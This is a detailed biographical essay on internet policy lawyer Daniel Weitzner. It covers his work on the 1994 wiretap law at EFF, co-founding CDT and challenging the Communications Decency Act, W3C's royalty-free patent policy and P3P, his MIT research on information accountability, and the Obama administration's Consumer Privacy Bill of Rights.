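# Daniel Weitzner's career: from the Electronic Frontier Foundation to the White House and MIT

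## Advocacy in Washington: the 1994 wiretap law, the founding of CDT and the fight over online indecency

Daniel J. Weitzner, often called Danny, is an American lawyer who has worked on internet policy since the early 1990s. He began as an advocate in Washington, moved to the body that sets technical standards for the web, served in the Obama administration, and now directs an internet policy programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His main posts:

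- by August 1994: Deputy Policy Director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group founded in 1990
- December 1994 to 1998: co-founder and Deputy Director of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington policy group
- September 1998 to July 2009: policy director for technology and society at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)
- 2009 to 2011: the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency
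- 2011 to 2012: White House Deputy Chief Technology Officer for Internet Policy
- after 2012: MIT again, as founding director of its Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI)

The standards dates come from W3C's list of former staff, and the White House dates come from *Daniel J. Weitzner*, his contributor page on Lawfare, a site about law and national security. *Daniel Weitzner*, his biography on the site of MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists a B.A. in philosophy from Swarthmore College and a law degree from Buffalo Law School, but gives no year for either degree or for his arrival at EFF. He was there by 9 August 1994, when a press statement about the first big case of his career quoted him with his EFF title.

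### The 1994 wiretap law

The FBI feared that digital switches, mobile phones and new calling features would prevent phone companies from carrying out valid wiretap orders. It wanted a law requiring companies to build networks that police could tap. In *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*, Leahy (1992) described to the Senate an early version that would have required equipment makers and service providers to accommodate law enforcement as they developed their products. Congress did not pass that version, but in 1994 it passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), also called the Digital Telephony Act.

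The public debate never settled how badly the FBI needed the law. At a joint hearing on 11 August 1994, according to EFF's *Summary of 8/11 DT Hearing* (1994), FBI director Louis Freeh cited at least 183 cases in which agents had run into serious difficulty, but the details were classified. Under questioning, he conceded that many of the cases involved pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials, rather than wiretaps. But an official from Congress's audit office testified that agents often didn't ask for a wiretap order when they knew the carrier couldn't comply, so a count of failed orders would miss some of the problem.

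EFF had fought these proposals since 1992. It changed course in 1994, when Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, two Democrats who had helped stop the earlier bills, concluded that some bill would pass that year. They drafted a narrower one and asked EFF to help. On the day they introduced it, EFF released a statement in which Jerry Berman, its policy director and Weitzner's superior, said he still did not think the legislation was necessary, but that if Congress was going to pass something, it should be this bill (EFF 1994).

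EFF was proudest of the provision on transactional records, which show whom a person contacted or what they accessed online, but not the content of their messages. Examples in EFF's analysis include the addresses to which someone sent email, the discussion groups they joined and the films they ordered on pay-per-view. Investigators could previously get such records with a subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval. Under the bill, they had to convince a judge with "specific and articulable facts" that the particular records they wanted were relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. This standard was lower than the probable cause needed to read the messages themselves, but much higher than the one for lists of ordinary phone calls, which police could still get without a judge's approval. EFF also expected that having to go to court would make prosecutors less likely to request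 records speculatively.

In the statement, Weitzner called the requirement to go to court "a major new privacy protection" for everyone who used online systems. An older biography, CircleID's *Daniel J. Weitzner*, goes further and says his advocacy "won" the 1994 protections for email and web logs. Records from the time show that he worked on the issue and spoke for EFF about it, but not how much of the result was due to him. Berman gave the testimony, and reporters described him as the negotiator. EFF itself thanked the legislators.

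The bill's design requirements covered local phone companies, mobile carriers and other common carriers. It also explicitly excluded internet providers, email systems, bulletin boards and online services such as America Online. Roy Neel of the United States Telephone Association complained at the August hearing that this exclusion would create "safe harbors for criminals". Berman replied that online traffic ran over phone lines, so the FBI could tap it there. Freeh accepted the exclusion for the moment but said he expected Congress to look at it again if it caused trouble. Under other clauses, carriers didn't have to decrypt messages unless they held the key, and a carrier's own employee had to switch on each tap, which ruled out remote access by police.

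The bill authorised $500 million over four years to reimburse carriers for refitting their networks. The FBI said that would cover all reasonable costs, while the industry estimated the cost at five to ten times as much. EFF wanted to use this gap as a safeguard by requiring carriers to comply only as far as the government paid. The final act did this only in part. Equipment in place by the start of 1995 counted as compliant until the government paid for changes or the carrier replaced it, but carriers generally had to bear the cost for newer equipment.

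Other civil liberties groups thought EFF had made a bad bargain. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 1994) objected that nobody had established the need for the law and that its principle "could easily be applied to all emerging information technologies". It feared a later ban on encryption outside government-designed systems. In a letter of 22 September, the ACLU (1994) objected to any mandate to redesign networks solely for wiretapping. Narrowing the bill could not answer that objection, because such a mandate was its central purpose. The ACLU admitted that it had not taken an active part in the subcommittee's work. EFF's defenders had this kind of absence in mind when they talked about being effective.

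Garfinkel (1994) reported a harsher charge from Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's director, in the *Boston Globe* article *Cyberspace confrontation*. Earlier versions of the bill would have had phone companies recover their costs through higher rates. Rotenberg said that once the government offered to pay, the companies dropped their objection to the bill, and so did EFF. Telecommunications companies did give EFF $155,000 in 1993, roughly 15 percent of its contributions of about $1.05 million. But the timing doesn't fit the charge well. The $500 million was already in the bill in August, when Neel was still telling Congress that the law was unnecessary and the costs open-ended. EFF also had a civil liberties argument for tying surveillance to a fixed budget. Because the clause suited both the companies and the privacy case, it proves little about EFF's motives.

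Andrew Taubman, EFF's executive director, told Garfinkel that EFF saw that session as the best chance to get anything for privacy because many allies in Congress were retiring or losing their seats. He said this in December, after the November elections had borne the prediction out. Michael Riddle, an EFF member, was not convinced that a well-run campaign would have failed. There's no way to test that. Both houses passed the bill by voice vote in early October, so no tally shows how much opposition a campaign could have built on. President Clinton signed the bill that month.

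The internet exclusion kept its original breadth for eleven years. In 2005, at the request of the Justice Department and the FBI, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended CALEA to broadband access providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary phone network. It relied on a clause of the act that lets the commission treat a service as a carrier if it replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service". EFF and CDT were among those who challenged the order, but a federal appeals court upheld it 2–1 in 2006. Freeh's re-examination thus came from a regulator rather than Congress, and EPIC was right that the principle would spread. Email services and websites remain outside the design mandate, however, and the ban on encryption did not arrive, though the fear of one had some basis. MIT OpenCourseWare's *1994* (2005) quotes declassified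 documents in which officials in 1991 described digital telephony as a "beachhead" for "the encryption fix". Weitzner would return to the argument over built-in government access to encrypted data at MIT.

The Supreme Court considered the court-order standard in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators of a string of robberies had used the 1994 provision to get 127 days of one suspect's mobile phone location records. The Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search requiring a warrant, and that the 1994 standard required a showing well short of probable cause. In 1994 EFF had praised another clause of the bill as a major safeguard against turning mobile networks into tracking systems, because it kept police from getting location data under pen register authority. But police later got such data through the records provision, EFF's favourite part of the bill. *Carpenter* was a narrow ruling,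 and the 1994 standard still applies to many other kinds of transactional record.

### Leaving EFF and founding CDT

The bill also broke up EFF's Washington office. By the end of December 1994, Berman had left to start CDT, and the policy staff had gone with him. Accounts differ on whether he left voluntarily.

The most detailed account is *Changes in the Wind At EFF* (Meeks, 1994), published in an online newsletter on 20 December. It reported that EFF's board had fired Berman in October for mismanaging its organisation and finances, with no suggestion of impropriety. The board had earlier split Berman's job, leaving him in charge of policy and hiring Taubman to run the office. Meeks wrote that directors thought the wiretap compromise was good work but no longer wanted EFF to be that kind of organisation. Berman called the report of a firing "baloney" and asked whether anyone had considered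 that he might have wanted to leave. Taubman would say only that there had been a "mutual parting of the ways".

Garfinkel's two reports conflict. In the *Globe* on 29 December, he wrote that three top officials had "abruptly resigned" and that Berman was telling friends the directors had had second thoughts about the compromise. A few weeks later, in *A Hackers Group Is Hacked*, Garfinkel (1995) wrote that EFF had "dismissed" Berman. Meeks's version seems likelier because it includes a date, a reason and a board decision, though it rests largely on unnamed insiders. A dismissal followed by an agreed announcement would explain most of what everyone said.

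Weitzner's case is simpler, since nobody reported that the board had pushed out the staff. Meeks reported that the whole policy department resigned to join Berman, and Garfinkel counted four staff members in his second report. Together with Berman, that matches the usual list of five founders: Berman, Janlori Goldman, Deirdre Mulligan, Jonah Seiger and Weitzner. None of the three news reports names Weitzner, so his place on the list depends on later accounts, mostly from institutions he has worked for.

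Meeks reported that AT&T, Bell Atlantic, Nynex, Apple and Microsoft provided seed funding for CDT, and that all of them except Nynex had given EFF a combined $235,000 in 1993. The individual gifts in Garfinkel's 1995 report add up to the same sum. Neither reporter could say how much the companies had pledged to CDT. Critics who thought corporate money had softened EFF's position on wiretapping now saw much the same donors backing much the same people, without a dissatisfied membership to answer to.

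### Abundance, user control and the Communications Decency Act

In the new group's next fight, the companies and the civil libertarians wanted the same thing. In 1995 Senators James Exon and Slade Gorton introduced the Communications Decency Act (CDA), which would make it a crime to send or make available "indecent" material online. In *On The Net, Reject Government Censorship In Favor Of Responsibility Among Users*, published in *The Scientist*, Weitzner conceded that protecting minors was a noble goal but called the bill's means "neither constitutional nor effective". He was especially worried about holding network providers, including universities, responsible for everything that passed over their systems.

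The constitutional obstacle was *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation*, a 1978 case about a radio broadcast of the comedian George Carlin's monologue on seven dirty words. Under the usual test, called strict scrutiny, a US court strikes down a law that restricts speech for its content unless the government shows that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would do. In *Pacifica* the Supreme Court let the government penalise the broadcaster under a looser test, reasoning that radio comes into the home uninvited, that listeners can't know what is coming, and that children can easily hear it. The CDA might therefore survive if the courts treated the internet like radio, but almost certainly not if they treated it like print.

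In *Abundance and User Control*, published in the *Yale Law Journal*, Berman and Weitzner (1995) argued that whether the government could justify regulating content on the new networks depended on how engineers built them. Their first condition was abundance. Broadcasting and cable have a fixed number of channels, so somebody must decide who gets one. Adding channels doesn't solve this, because an operator with 500 will fill many of them with staggered showings of the same ten or twenty films. A decentralised network that anyone can publish on has no such gatekeeper and gives the government no scarce resource to ration. Their second condition was user control. If people can choose what they receive and parents can filter what their children see, the concern in *Pacifica* about indecent material reaching unwilling listeners and children no longer justifies regulating content.

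Berman and Weitzner's argument was conditional. They seldom used the word "internet", writing instead of "interactive media" whose shape was still open, and they called their proposals a "wish list". They were addressing engineers as much as judges, and feared that Congress would legislate before filtering tools had time to catch on. According to the CircleID biography, Weitzner was "the first" to advocate user control technologies. Morris and Wong (2009), two CDT lawyers who had good reason to be generous, call him and Berman only "early proponents" in their history, *Revisiting User Control*.

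Congress passed the CDA anyway, and it became law in February 1996. The ACLU immediately sued in Philadelphia. In its first filing, the Justice Department claimed "compelling parallels" with *Pacifica*, as Berman and Weitzner had expected. A second lawsuit soon followed, on behalf of the American Library Association, America Online and other companies and organisations. According to Morris and Wong, CDT coordinated this suit and hired the law firm Jenner & Block, with Berman and Weitzner as "instrumental organizers". Morris was one of the lead lawyers, so this is a participant's account, though a specific one. A key purpose of the second suit was to present the case for user control to the judges. The court joined the two cases and heard extensive evidence about parental controls on America Online and programs such as Net Nanny. It found that a "reasonably effective" way for parents to block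 sexual material would soon be widely available, and it struck down the indecency provisions.

The Supreme Court affirmed in *Reno v. ACLU* in June 1997. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the factors behind *Pacifica* "are not present in cyberspace", since users seldom come across content by accident. Berman and Weitzner had argued for this result, but it is unclear how much their theory contributed to it. Morris and Wong concede that the Court gave user control technology little attention, although it did acknowledge the tools. The evidence about filters mattered more in the trial court, and the theory was most influential after *Reno*.

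Those came with Congress's second attempt, the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which aimed at commercial websites carrying material harmful to minors. In 2004 the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the law on hold, reasoning that filters were less restrictive and probably more effective. By then the objections to filters were well developed. Filters let some pornography through and block some harmless pages. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, added that many families can't afford filters or can't supervise their use. He also argued that since filters already existed, telling Congress to rely on them amounted to telling it to do nothing.

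The courts replied that filters did not have to be perfect, only at least as effective as the law. When the case went back for trial, the judge found that filters blocked around 95 percent of sexually explicit material, and that about 55 percent of such sites were hosted abroad, where the law would not reach them. Over-blocking troubled the majority less because an adult who wanted a blocked page could switch the filter off. Congress could still act without threatening publishers with prison, by subsidising filters or teaching parents to use them. The litigation ended in 2009, and the law never took effect.

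The reply about over-blocking holds only while filtering is voluntary. In 2000 Congress required schools and libraries to install filters to receive certain federal funds. The library association that had led CDT's suit objected, but the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 2003. Morris and Wong regard such mandates as a First Amendment problem because filtering, which CDT had promoted as an alternative to censorship, then blocks lawful speech for adults too.

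The larger setback came in June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Texas had passed a law requiring commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of a site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. A trial judge blocked it in 2023, partly on the ground that filtering was less restrictive. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had been in the 2004 majority, wrote that a state may keep such material from minors and may therefore ask for proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a state need not choose the least restrictive means. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the Court should keep the stricter test and require Texas to show that no less burdensome method would work as well. The majority did not overrule *Reno*, and the availability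 of filters remains a good argument against a law that bans speech adults are entitled to see, but a state defending a law like Texas's no longer has to explain why filters aren't enough.

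## Web standards at W3C and research at MIT: patents, privacy and accountability

On 24 June 1998 W3C (1998) announced that Weitzner would become its Technology and Society Domain Leader. Tim Berners-Lee had founded the consortium four years earlier, and it calls its finished standards Recommendations. Weitzner was to lead its public policy work around the world and manage its technologies for social questions such as privacy. He had already worked with W3C in 1995, as public policy co-chair of the steering committee for PICS, a labelling system that let filters recognise unsuitable pages. PICS was a practical counterpart to his argument for user control.

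The post also took him to MIT, whose Laboratory for Computer Science ran W3C jointly with INRIA in France and Keio University in Japan. By July 2000 he held a research appointment at the laboratory and taught internet public policy at MIT, according to *Danny Weitzner*, his biography on the Child Online Protection Act commission's website.

### How patents reached the web

A patent holder can forbid others to use an invention or charge them to use it. This power grows when the invention becomes part of a standard, because anyone making compatible software then has to use it. The web avoided this problem at first. CERN, the physics laboratory where Berners-Lee invented the web, put the basic technology in the public domain in 1993, and W3C had no licensing disputes in its early years.

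Weitzner (2005), in *Introducing the W3C Patent Policy*, dates the change to 1998 and 1999, when patent claims held up five specifications: P3P, a format for privacy policies; XLink, for links between documents; XPointer, for links to specific parts of a document; VoiceXML, for spoken interaction with computers; and CSS, which controls how pages look. Another W3C slide presentation leaves out VoiceXML and adds a later claim, from 2003, by the company Eolas against HTML.

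The P3P dispute is the best documented. The company Intermind had patented ways of controlling the exchange of information between a user's computer and a server, and wanted royalties on products that used P3P. MIT Technology Review's *Guerilla Webfare* (1999) pointed out that Intermind was itself a W3C member. In May 1999 W3C publicly asked developers for "prior art", evidence that somebody had used the technique before Intermind, which can invalidate a patent. It received more than 100 substantial contributions.

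W3C also hired a patent lawyer, Barry Rein. As *World Wide Web Consortium Clears Patent Hurdle for Web Privacy* (1999) explains, he concluded that software could follow P3P without infringing the patent. Intermind's claims covered a structure that packaged data with the instructions for using them, and P3P had no such structure. W3C had paid for this opinion and it wasn't a court ruling, but Intermind's successor company later said it did not intend to charge. By then, according to W3C, the dispute had stalled P3P for a year. Weitzner said the consortium hoped "not to make this a regular practice".

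### The 2001 draft and the protest

W3C began work on a patent policy that same October, in a working group that Weitzner chaired. The public draft came out in August 2001. Weitzner edited it and co-wrote it with Rein and representatives of Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Philips and Apple. *W3C Patent Policy Framework* (Herman, Peterson and colleagues, 2001) proposed that each W3C working group declare at the start whether its standard had to be royalty-free or could carry royalties on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" (RAND) terms. Under RAND terms, a patent holder may charge but must license everyone who asks and treat similar customers alike. The existing rules encouraged unencumbered standards and required disclosure of patents. The draft would have gone further by committing all members to license on at least RAND terms, unless they opted out for particular patents.

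The public had until 30 September to comment, which the draft described as the public's only opportunity. W3C received more than 2,000 comments, mostly negative, and extended the deadline to 11 October, according to eWeek's *W3C to reconsider patents in standards* (2001). Eric Raymond, president of the Open Source Initiative, called the royalty option an attempt to "hijack the standards process".

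The main objection was that royalties would shut out open-source software. Anyone may copy and share such a program for free, so its developers often have no sales revenue from which to pay a fee and don't know how many copies exist. A fee of a dollar a copy, even if charged to every developer alike, would still exclude them. Others predicted that the web would split as developers built free substitutes for patented standards, as they had built the PNG image format to avoid GIF. The protest contained less argument than its size suggests. W3C's *Public Issues for Patent Policy Framework of 20010816* (2001) records form letters and messages from people who thought they would have to pay to use the web, along with a few in favour of RAND. But the open-source objection was serious, and the draft contained no answer to it.

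Weitzner answered questions that autumn from readers of Slashdot, a technology news site. In *W3C's RAND Point Man Responds* he gave the working group's reasons for the royalty option: patented standards had worked well for CD players and phones, a ban might deny the web the best technology, and companies might take their standards work elsewhere. He also said that core web standards should be royalty-free, and that even the August draft would make this more certain than relying on goodwill, as W3C had until then. When a reader asked whether a fixed fee per copy counted as "non-discriminatory", he replied that the group still had to work out how its licences would fit with open-source ones. He was answering as chairman, so it's hard to tell how much of the case for royalties was his own.

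W3C then brought open-source representatives into the group, among them Eben Moglen of the Free Software Foundation and Bruce Perens, and began publishing its minutes. The companies also disagreed among themselves. Berlind (2002) reported that Hewlett-Packard withdrew in October 2001 as co-submitter of WSDL, a language for describing web services, because its other authors would not make it royalty-free.

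In February 2002 a new draft dropped the royalty option and required everyone who worked on a standard to license essential patents for free. Weitzner told InternetNews, in *W3C Removes RAND From Patent Policy*, that independent developers, the open-source community and "many, many of our members" had asked for this. By April he was telling US antitrust officials that RAND was unlikely to be accepted on the web. *W3C's Daniel Weitzner Testifies on Patents and IP Licensing Terms* (Cover Pages, 2002) reports that he also said even an invalid patent could stifle development because of the risk of litigation. Most of these statements concerned what web developers would accept, so they don't show whether he had changed his mind or had always preferred royalty-free standards.

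The warning that companies would go elsewhere was partly true. An eWeek editorial that month, *Web Patents* (2002), complained that IBM and Microsoft had moved some of their web services work to new organisations that allowed royalties.

The group still had to decide how to handle patents that emerged late. Olavsrud (2002), in *Is There Room for Royalties in W3C Recommendations?*, described how W3C might spend years on a specification, only for an outside company to reveal a patent and refuse to license it for free. W3C would then have to choose between scrapping the work and negotiating a fee. The final policy left limited room for negotiating a fee.

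Berners-Lee approved the policy on 20 May 2003. In his decision, which Cover Pages reproduces in part, he wrote that more members had supported it than any recent technical Recommendation, but acknowledged that some had opposed it. Weitzner later went further in his slides for *Standards, Patents and the Dynamics of Innovation on the Web*, where he wrote that the policy had the highest member support of any W3C action. In an email the day after the approval, *W3C approves patent policy for royalty-free standards* (2003), he wrote that W3C was the first standards body he knew of to make such a commitment.

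### How the policy works

The policy, which W3C (2004) reissued with minor changes, generally requires anyone who joins a working group to license their essential patent claims to everybody, worldwide, without charge. A claim is essential only if implementing the required parts of the standard would necessarily infringe it. The licence lasts for the life of the patent, but the owner may limit it to implementations of the standard and charge for the same invention in other products. The owner may also demand free licences in return, and may suspend the licence of anyone who sues it over patents essential to a W3C standard. Members who stay out of a working group make no such promise, whereas the 2001 draft would have bound them to RAND terms by default.

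Members must also disclose a patent, but only if someone who receives W3C's request knows of it and believes it is essential. Members don't have to search their files, or disclose patents they have already committed to license for free.

Suppose a company that owns a patent on synchronising captions with video joins a group writing a captioning standard. On 1 March, the group publishes its first public draft, which requires the patented method. The company has 150 days from that date, until 29 July, to exclude the patent by naming the specific claims it refuses to license, and it can do so and stay in the group. If it does nothing, it must license the patent for free, even to its rivals. It can also resign within 90 days of the draft, by 30 May, and owe no licence. If the group later adds a feature covered by another of the company's patents, the company can exclude that patent until 60 days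 after the "last call" draft. These deadlines reveal most refusals while the group can still change its design fairly easily.

If the company excludes its patent, W3C sets up a Patent Advisory Group, which includes representatives of the members in the working group. The advisory group may find that the problem has gone away, tell the working group to design around the patent, or ask for further legal analysis. It may also recommend stopping the work or, if W3C has already issued the standard, rescinding it. The advisory group can propose including the patented technique on terms that are not royalty-free only after trying to resolve the conflict in other ways, and its members must agree by consensus. The public then comments on the proposal, W3C's members review it, and the Director makes a decision. Weitzner said in 2003 that an exception would need nearly unanimous support.

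W3C's patent policy does not bind companies that never joined a working group, though it gives W3C a procedure for responding to their patent claims. Not all standards bodies followed W3C's approach. Weitzner contrasts its single licensing option with the three at OASIS. He described experience with the policy up to July 2007 as "unremarkable", a favorable judgment for a patent policy, but he had chaired the group that wrote it.

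### P3P: privacy policies for browsers

P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, became a Recommendation in April 2002. Lorrie Cranor of AT&T Labs chaired the group that wrote it, and Weitzner was responsible for the project as head of the domain. P3P applied the idea of user control to privacy. A website's operator answered a standard set of multiple-choice questions about what data the site collected and why, and published the answers in a file that a browser could compare with the user's settings.

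*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of Claudia, who is visiting an online shop. The home page collects only routine access logs, which her settings allow, so it opens normally. The checkout page asks for her name, address, card number and telephone number, to be used only for her order. If she has asked for a warning whenever a site wants her telephone number, the browser interrupts and explains the policy, and she can continue or cancel. If she has asked for a warning only when a site would share the number or use it for something else, she sees no message.

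In the announcement by W3C (2002), Weitzner said P3P would enable "a whole new class of Web tools and services" to help users protect their privacy, and "a new level of transparency". Alexander Dix, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Brandenburg, was more cautious in the same announcement. He called P3P "a necessary but not sufficient condition for privacy" and said it could not replace legislation. P3P had no way to make sites follow their own privacy policies.

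It never became common. When researchers tested 5,739 websites in 2003, about 10 percent used it. Many of those sites did so because Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 blocked third-party cookies by default unless they came with an acceptable "compact policy", a string of short codes summarising how the site used cookies. (A third-party cookie is one set by a company other than the site being visited, often an advertiser.) But the browser checked only for combinations of codes that it classed as unsatisfactory. It ignored meaningless codes and didn't check for missing ones, so sites had little reason to make their compact policies accurate.

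For *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) at Carnegie Mellon University collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34 percent. Of the 100 most visited sites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those had errors. Amazon's consisted of the single made-up code "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's had read "HONK". Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid policy as a way around cookie blocking, and the researchers found that policy 2,756 times. Internet Explorer allowed cookies from 98 percent of the sites with invalid policies.

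Some hosting companies repeated the same mistake across many sites, which inflated the 34 percent figure. Counted by domain, the error rate was 24 percent. But the software could detect only faulty or contradictory codes, so it missed policies that were well formed but false. One such policy, copied from a blog post, appeared 4,360 times without triggering an error. The researchers checked 30 of the sites using it by hand. Half had no privacy policy that a person could read, and none of the other sites' policies matched their codes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seemed to have the authority to act against false compact policies, but had not done so by 2010.

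The working group stopped developing version 1.1 in 2006 for lack of support from software makers. W3C formally retired that version on 30 August 2018 and now lists the original version as retired too. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) found that newer proposals for simple privacy symbols and one-time settings recalled the debates of the 1990s. Weitzner later encountered a similar proposal, Do Not Track, in government.

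### Information accountability

After P3P, which concerned what a site promised before it collected data, Weitzner's research at MIT turned to what happened to the data afterwards. Weitzner and Berners-Lee founded the Decentralized Information Group at CSAIL, according to Crompton's *Information accountability at a scale that matches the scale of Big Data*. They also helped found web science, the study of the web as a social and technical system, which they proposed with Wendy Hall, James Hendler and Nigel Shadbolt in *Science* in 2006.

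The group started from how law works offline. In their 2006 talk *Transparent Accountable Data Mining*, Weitzner, Abelson and McGuinness asked the audience who obeyed most laws, who had read all of them and who had ever been to court. They argued that people settle most questions about rules without going to court. They wanted the web to support rules in a similar way, instead of trying to block every possible violation in advance.

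Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues made the full case in *Information Accountability* (2007), an MIT technical report that then appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in June 2008. They argued that debates about privacy and copyright had focused too much on restricting access. Once information gets out, anyone can copy it. Keeping a fact secret may not help, because software can often infer it by combining other records that seem harmless on their own. They proposed designing systems around appropriate use. In a December 2007 talk of the same name, Weitzner offered US credit-reporting law as a model. It is fairly loose about what companies may collect and strict about how they may use it.

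A companion essay, *Beyond Secrecy* (2007), explains what such a system would need. Audit logs would record where each piece of data came from, how people had used it and which rules applied to it. A policy language would express those rules in machine-readable form, and reasoning software would check the logs for uses that broke them. Cryptography would serve mainly to prevent tampering with the logs and to prove where data came from, and less to keep data secret.

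Weitzner illustrated the idea with an example in an MIT CSAIL talk in August 2008. The US Centers for Disease Control is investigating a case of highly drug-resistant tuberculosis, but the patient is in a coma and can't name recent contacts or give permission to look at personal records. A system that relied on consent would block the investigators when speed mattered. An accountable system could give them access and record what they did, so that the software could flag it if another agency later used the same records for an unrelated purpose.

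The obvious objection to auditing is that it comes too late. *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist 2005) had already described an approach in which people get access first and are checked afterward. An audit can identify the employee who leaked a diagnosis, but it can't undo the disclosure. The best reply is that the prospect of being caught deters misuse, a subject Weitzner later took up with Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*. Deterrence may work on a hospital or a bank, which has a reputation to protect and can be sued, but it does much less against a thief who copies the data and disappears, so access controls remain necessary. The MIT group's page, *What we do*, describes accountability as both an alternative and a complement to them.

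Detailed logs are themselves a privacy risk, since they show who looked at whose data and why. They are also only as reliable as the organisation that keeps them. A company willing to send "HONK" to a browser has no more reason to keep an honest log unless someone can compel it to, and in 2008 the United States had no general privacy law requiring it.

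## Government service, 2009 to 2012: the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and international internet principles

After serving on the Obama administration's transition team, Weitzner joined the federal government in 2009 as associate administrator for policy at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. An archived NTIA organisation chart lists him in the post by September 2009. Much of his work over the next three years aimed to bring about a general privacy law or a substitute for one.

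### The Commerce Department's privacy paper

Federal law protected certain kinds of data, such as medical and financial records and data that websites collected from children. Most other data fell under "notice and choice," in which a website posted a privacy policy, people decided whether to use the site, and the FTC could act if the company violated its policy. In *Remarks of Associate Administrator Daniel Weitzner at the Consumer Watchdog Policy Conference*, given on 1 December 2010, Weitzner conceded that few people read these policies and that the language was usually vague. But he didn't want regulators to write detailed rules instead, because he argued that rulemaking takes years, while people form expectations about a new service within weeks or months.

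His alternative appeared two weeks later in the Department of Commerce's *Commercial Data Privacy and Innovation in the Internet Economy* (2010). Weitzner co-chaired the task force behind it with Marc Berejka, an adviser to Commerce Secretary Gary Locke. The paper cited a 2005 survey in which most American adults wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy could not sell their information. It recommended that the government recognise a full set of Fair Information Practice Principles, which date from the 1970s and include limits on use and a person's right to correct records. Companies and advocates would then write voluntary codes of conduct applying the principles to each industry. The paper also favoured more auditing and limits on how companies use data, both close to the information accountability he had worked on at MIT.

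A new privacy office in the Commerce Department would bring the parties together. Officials told reporters they wanted it there because an independent agency would have to wait for Congress, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. The administration later gave the job to NTIA itself.

The paper was a consultation and left open whether Congress should legislate. Most earlier commenters wanted stronger protection, though the Direct Marketing Association thought notice and choice still worked best. The paper supported relying on voluntary groups to produce rules, on the condition that there were "adequate back-stops", such as regulatory power, in case the groups failed to produce meaningful ones in time.

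### The White House post

In March 2011, Washington Technology's *NTIA's Daniel Weitzner expected to be named US Deputy CTO* (2011) reported his coming move to the White House. He succeeded Andrew McLaughlin as Deputy Chief Technology Officer for Internet Policy, one of three deputies under Aneesh Chopra. The job was in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. He could coordinate agencies, draft proposals and speak for the administration, but not issue regulations or bring cases against companies, so a privacy plan from his office needed NTIA, the FTC and Congress to carry it out.

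He stayed a little over a year. The Benton Institute's *Weitzner departing White House for MIT* gives his last day as 3 August 2012. In 2013 the International Association of Privacy Professionals gave him its Leadership Award.

### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

The plan came out on 23 February 2012 as the White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012). Despite its name, the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights was not a law. It set out seven principles for companies in sectors without a federal privacy statute of their own:

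- Individual control: people can control what data companies collect about them and how companies use it.
- Transparency: companies explain their privacy and security practices in terms people can understand.
- Respect for context: companies use data in ways that fit the setting in which people provided them.
- Security: companies handle data securely and responsibly.
- Access and accuracy: people can see and correct their data, to a degree that depends on how sensitive the data are and how much harm errors could do.
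- Focused collection: companies collect and keep only what they need.
- Accountability: companies take steps to make sure they follow the other principles, and answer to regulators and consumers if they don't.

One example in the report is a game company that records the unique identifier of each player's phone so that players can save their progress. Under the focused collection principle, the company should ask whether an identifier that is harder to link to other records would work as well. The accountability principle is less about whether one company passes data to another than about what the recipient does with the data. The report takes a weaker position on auditing than the 2010 paper, calling audits appropriate in some circumstances but not always necessary.

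Weitzner's biography at the National Academy of Public Administration describes him as "responsible for" the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. Records from the time suggest that he had a leading part in it. He presented the principles to reporters the day before publication (WAMC, 2012), and the notice of his departure described the privacy paper as the work he was known for. Cameron Kerry, the Commerce Department's general counsel, was also closely involved. Locke had credited him with an "instrumental role" in the 2010 paper, and he co-chaired the White House subcommittee that coordinated the policy.

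The principles were too general for a company to know exactly what they required, so the plan had four steps for turning them into enforceable rules.

First, NTIA would invite companies, consumer advocates and others to write a code of conduct for a particular business. The participants would set their own procedures and control the result. NTIA would help them find compromises but not impose its own view. Second, each company would decide whether to adopt the finished code. A company might adopt it to gain its customers' trust, and because the FTC would count adherence in the company's favour in any investigation.

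Third, the FTC would enforce the codes. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it has deceived its customers. The FTC accepted this role in its own privacy report a month later (Price, 2012, *FTC Issues Final Commission Report on Protecting Consumer Privacy*). Finally, Congress would write the seven principles into a law that the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce against every company it covered. A company that followed an FTC-approved code would be safe from prosecution under that law.

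The first three steps could start at once, without Congress. But until Congress passed a law, a company could avoid the whole scheme by not signing anything. Signing a code mostly gave companies a new obligation, whereas under a law it would have protected them from one they already had.

### A code for mobile apps

NTIA held the first meeting on 12 July 2012, three weeks before Weitzner left. It had picked how mobile apps tell users what data they collect as the topic, which it thought participants could settle in a reasonable time. A year later the group agreed to stop drafting and start testing NTIA's *Short Form Notice Code of Conduct to Promote Transparency* (2013).

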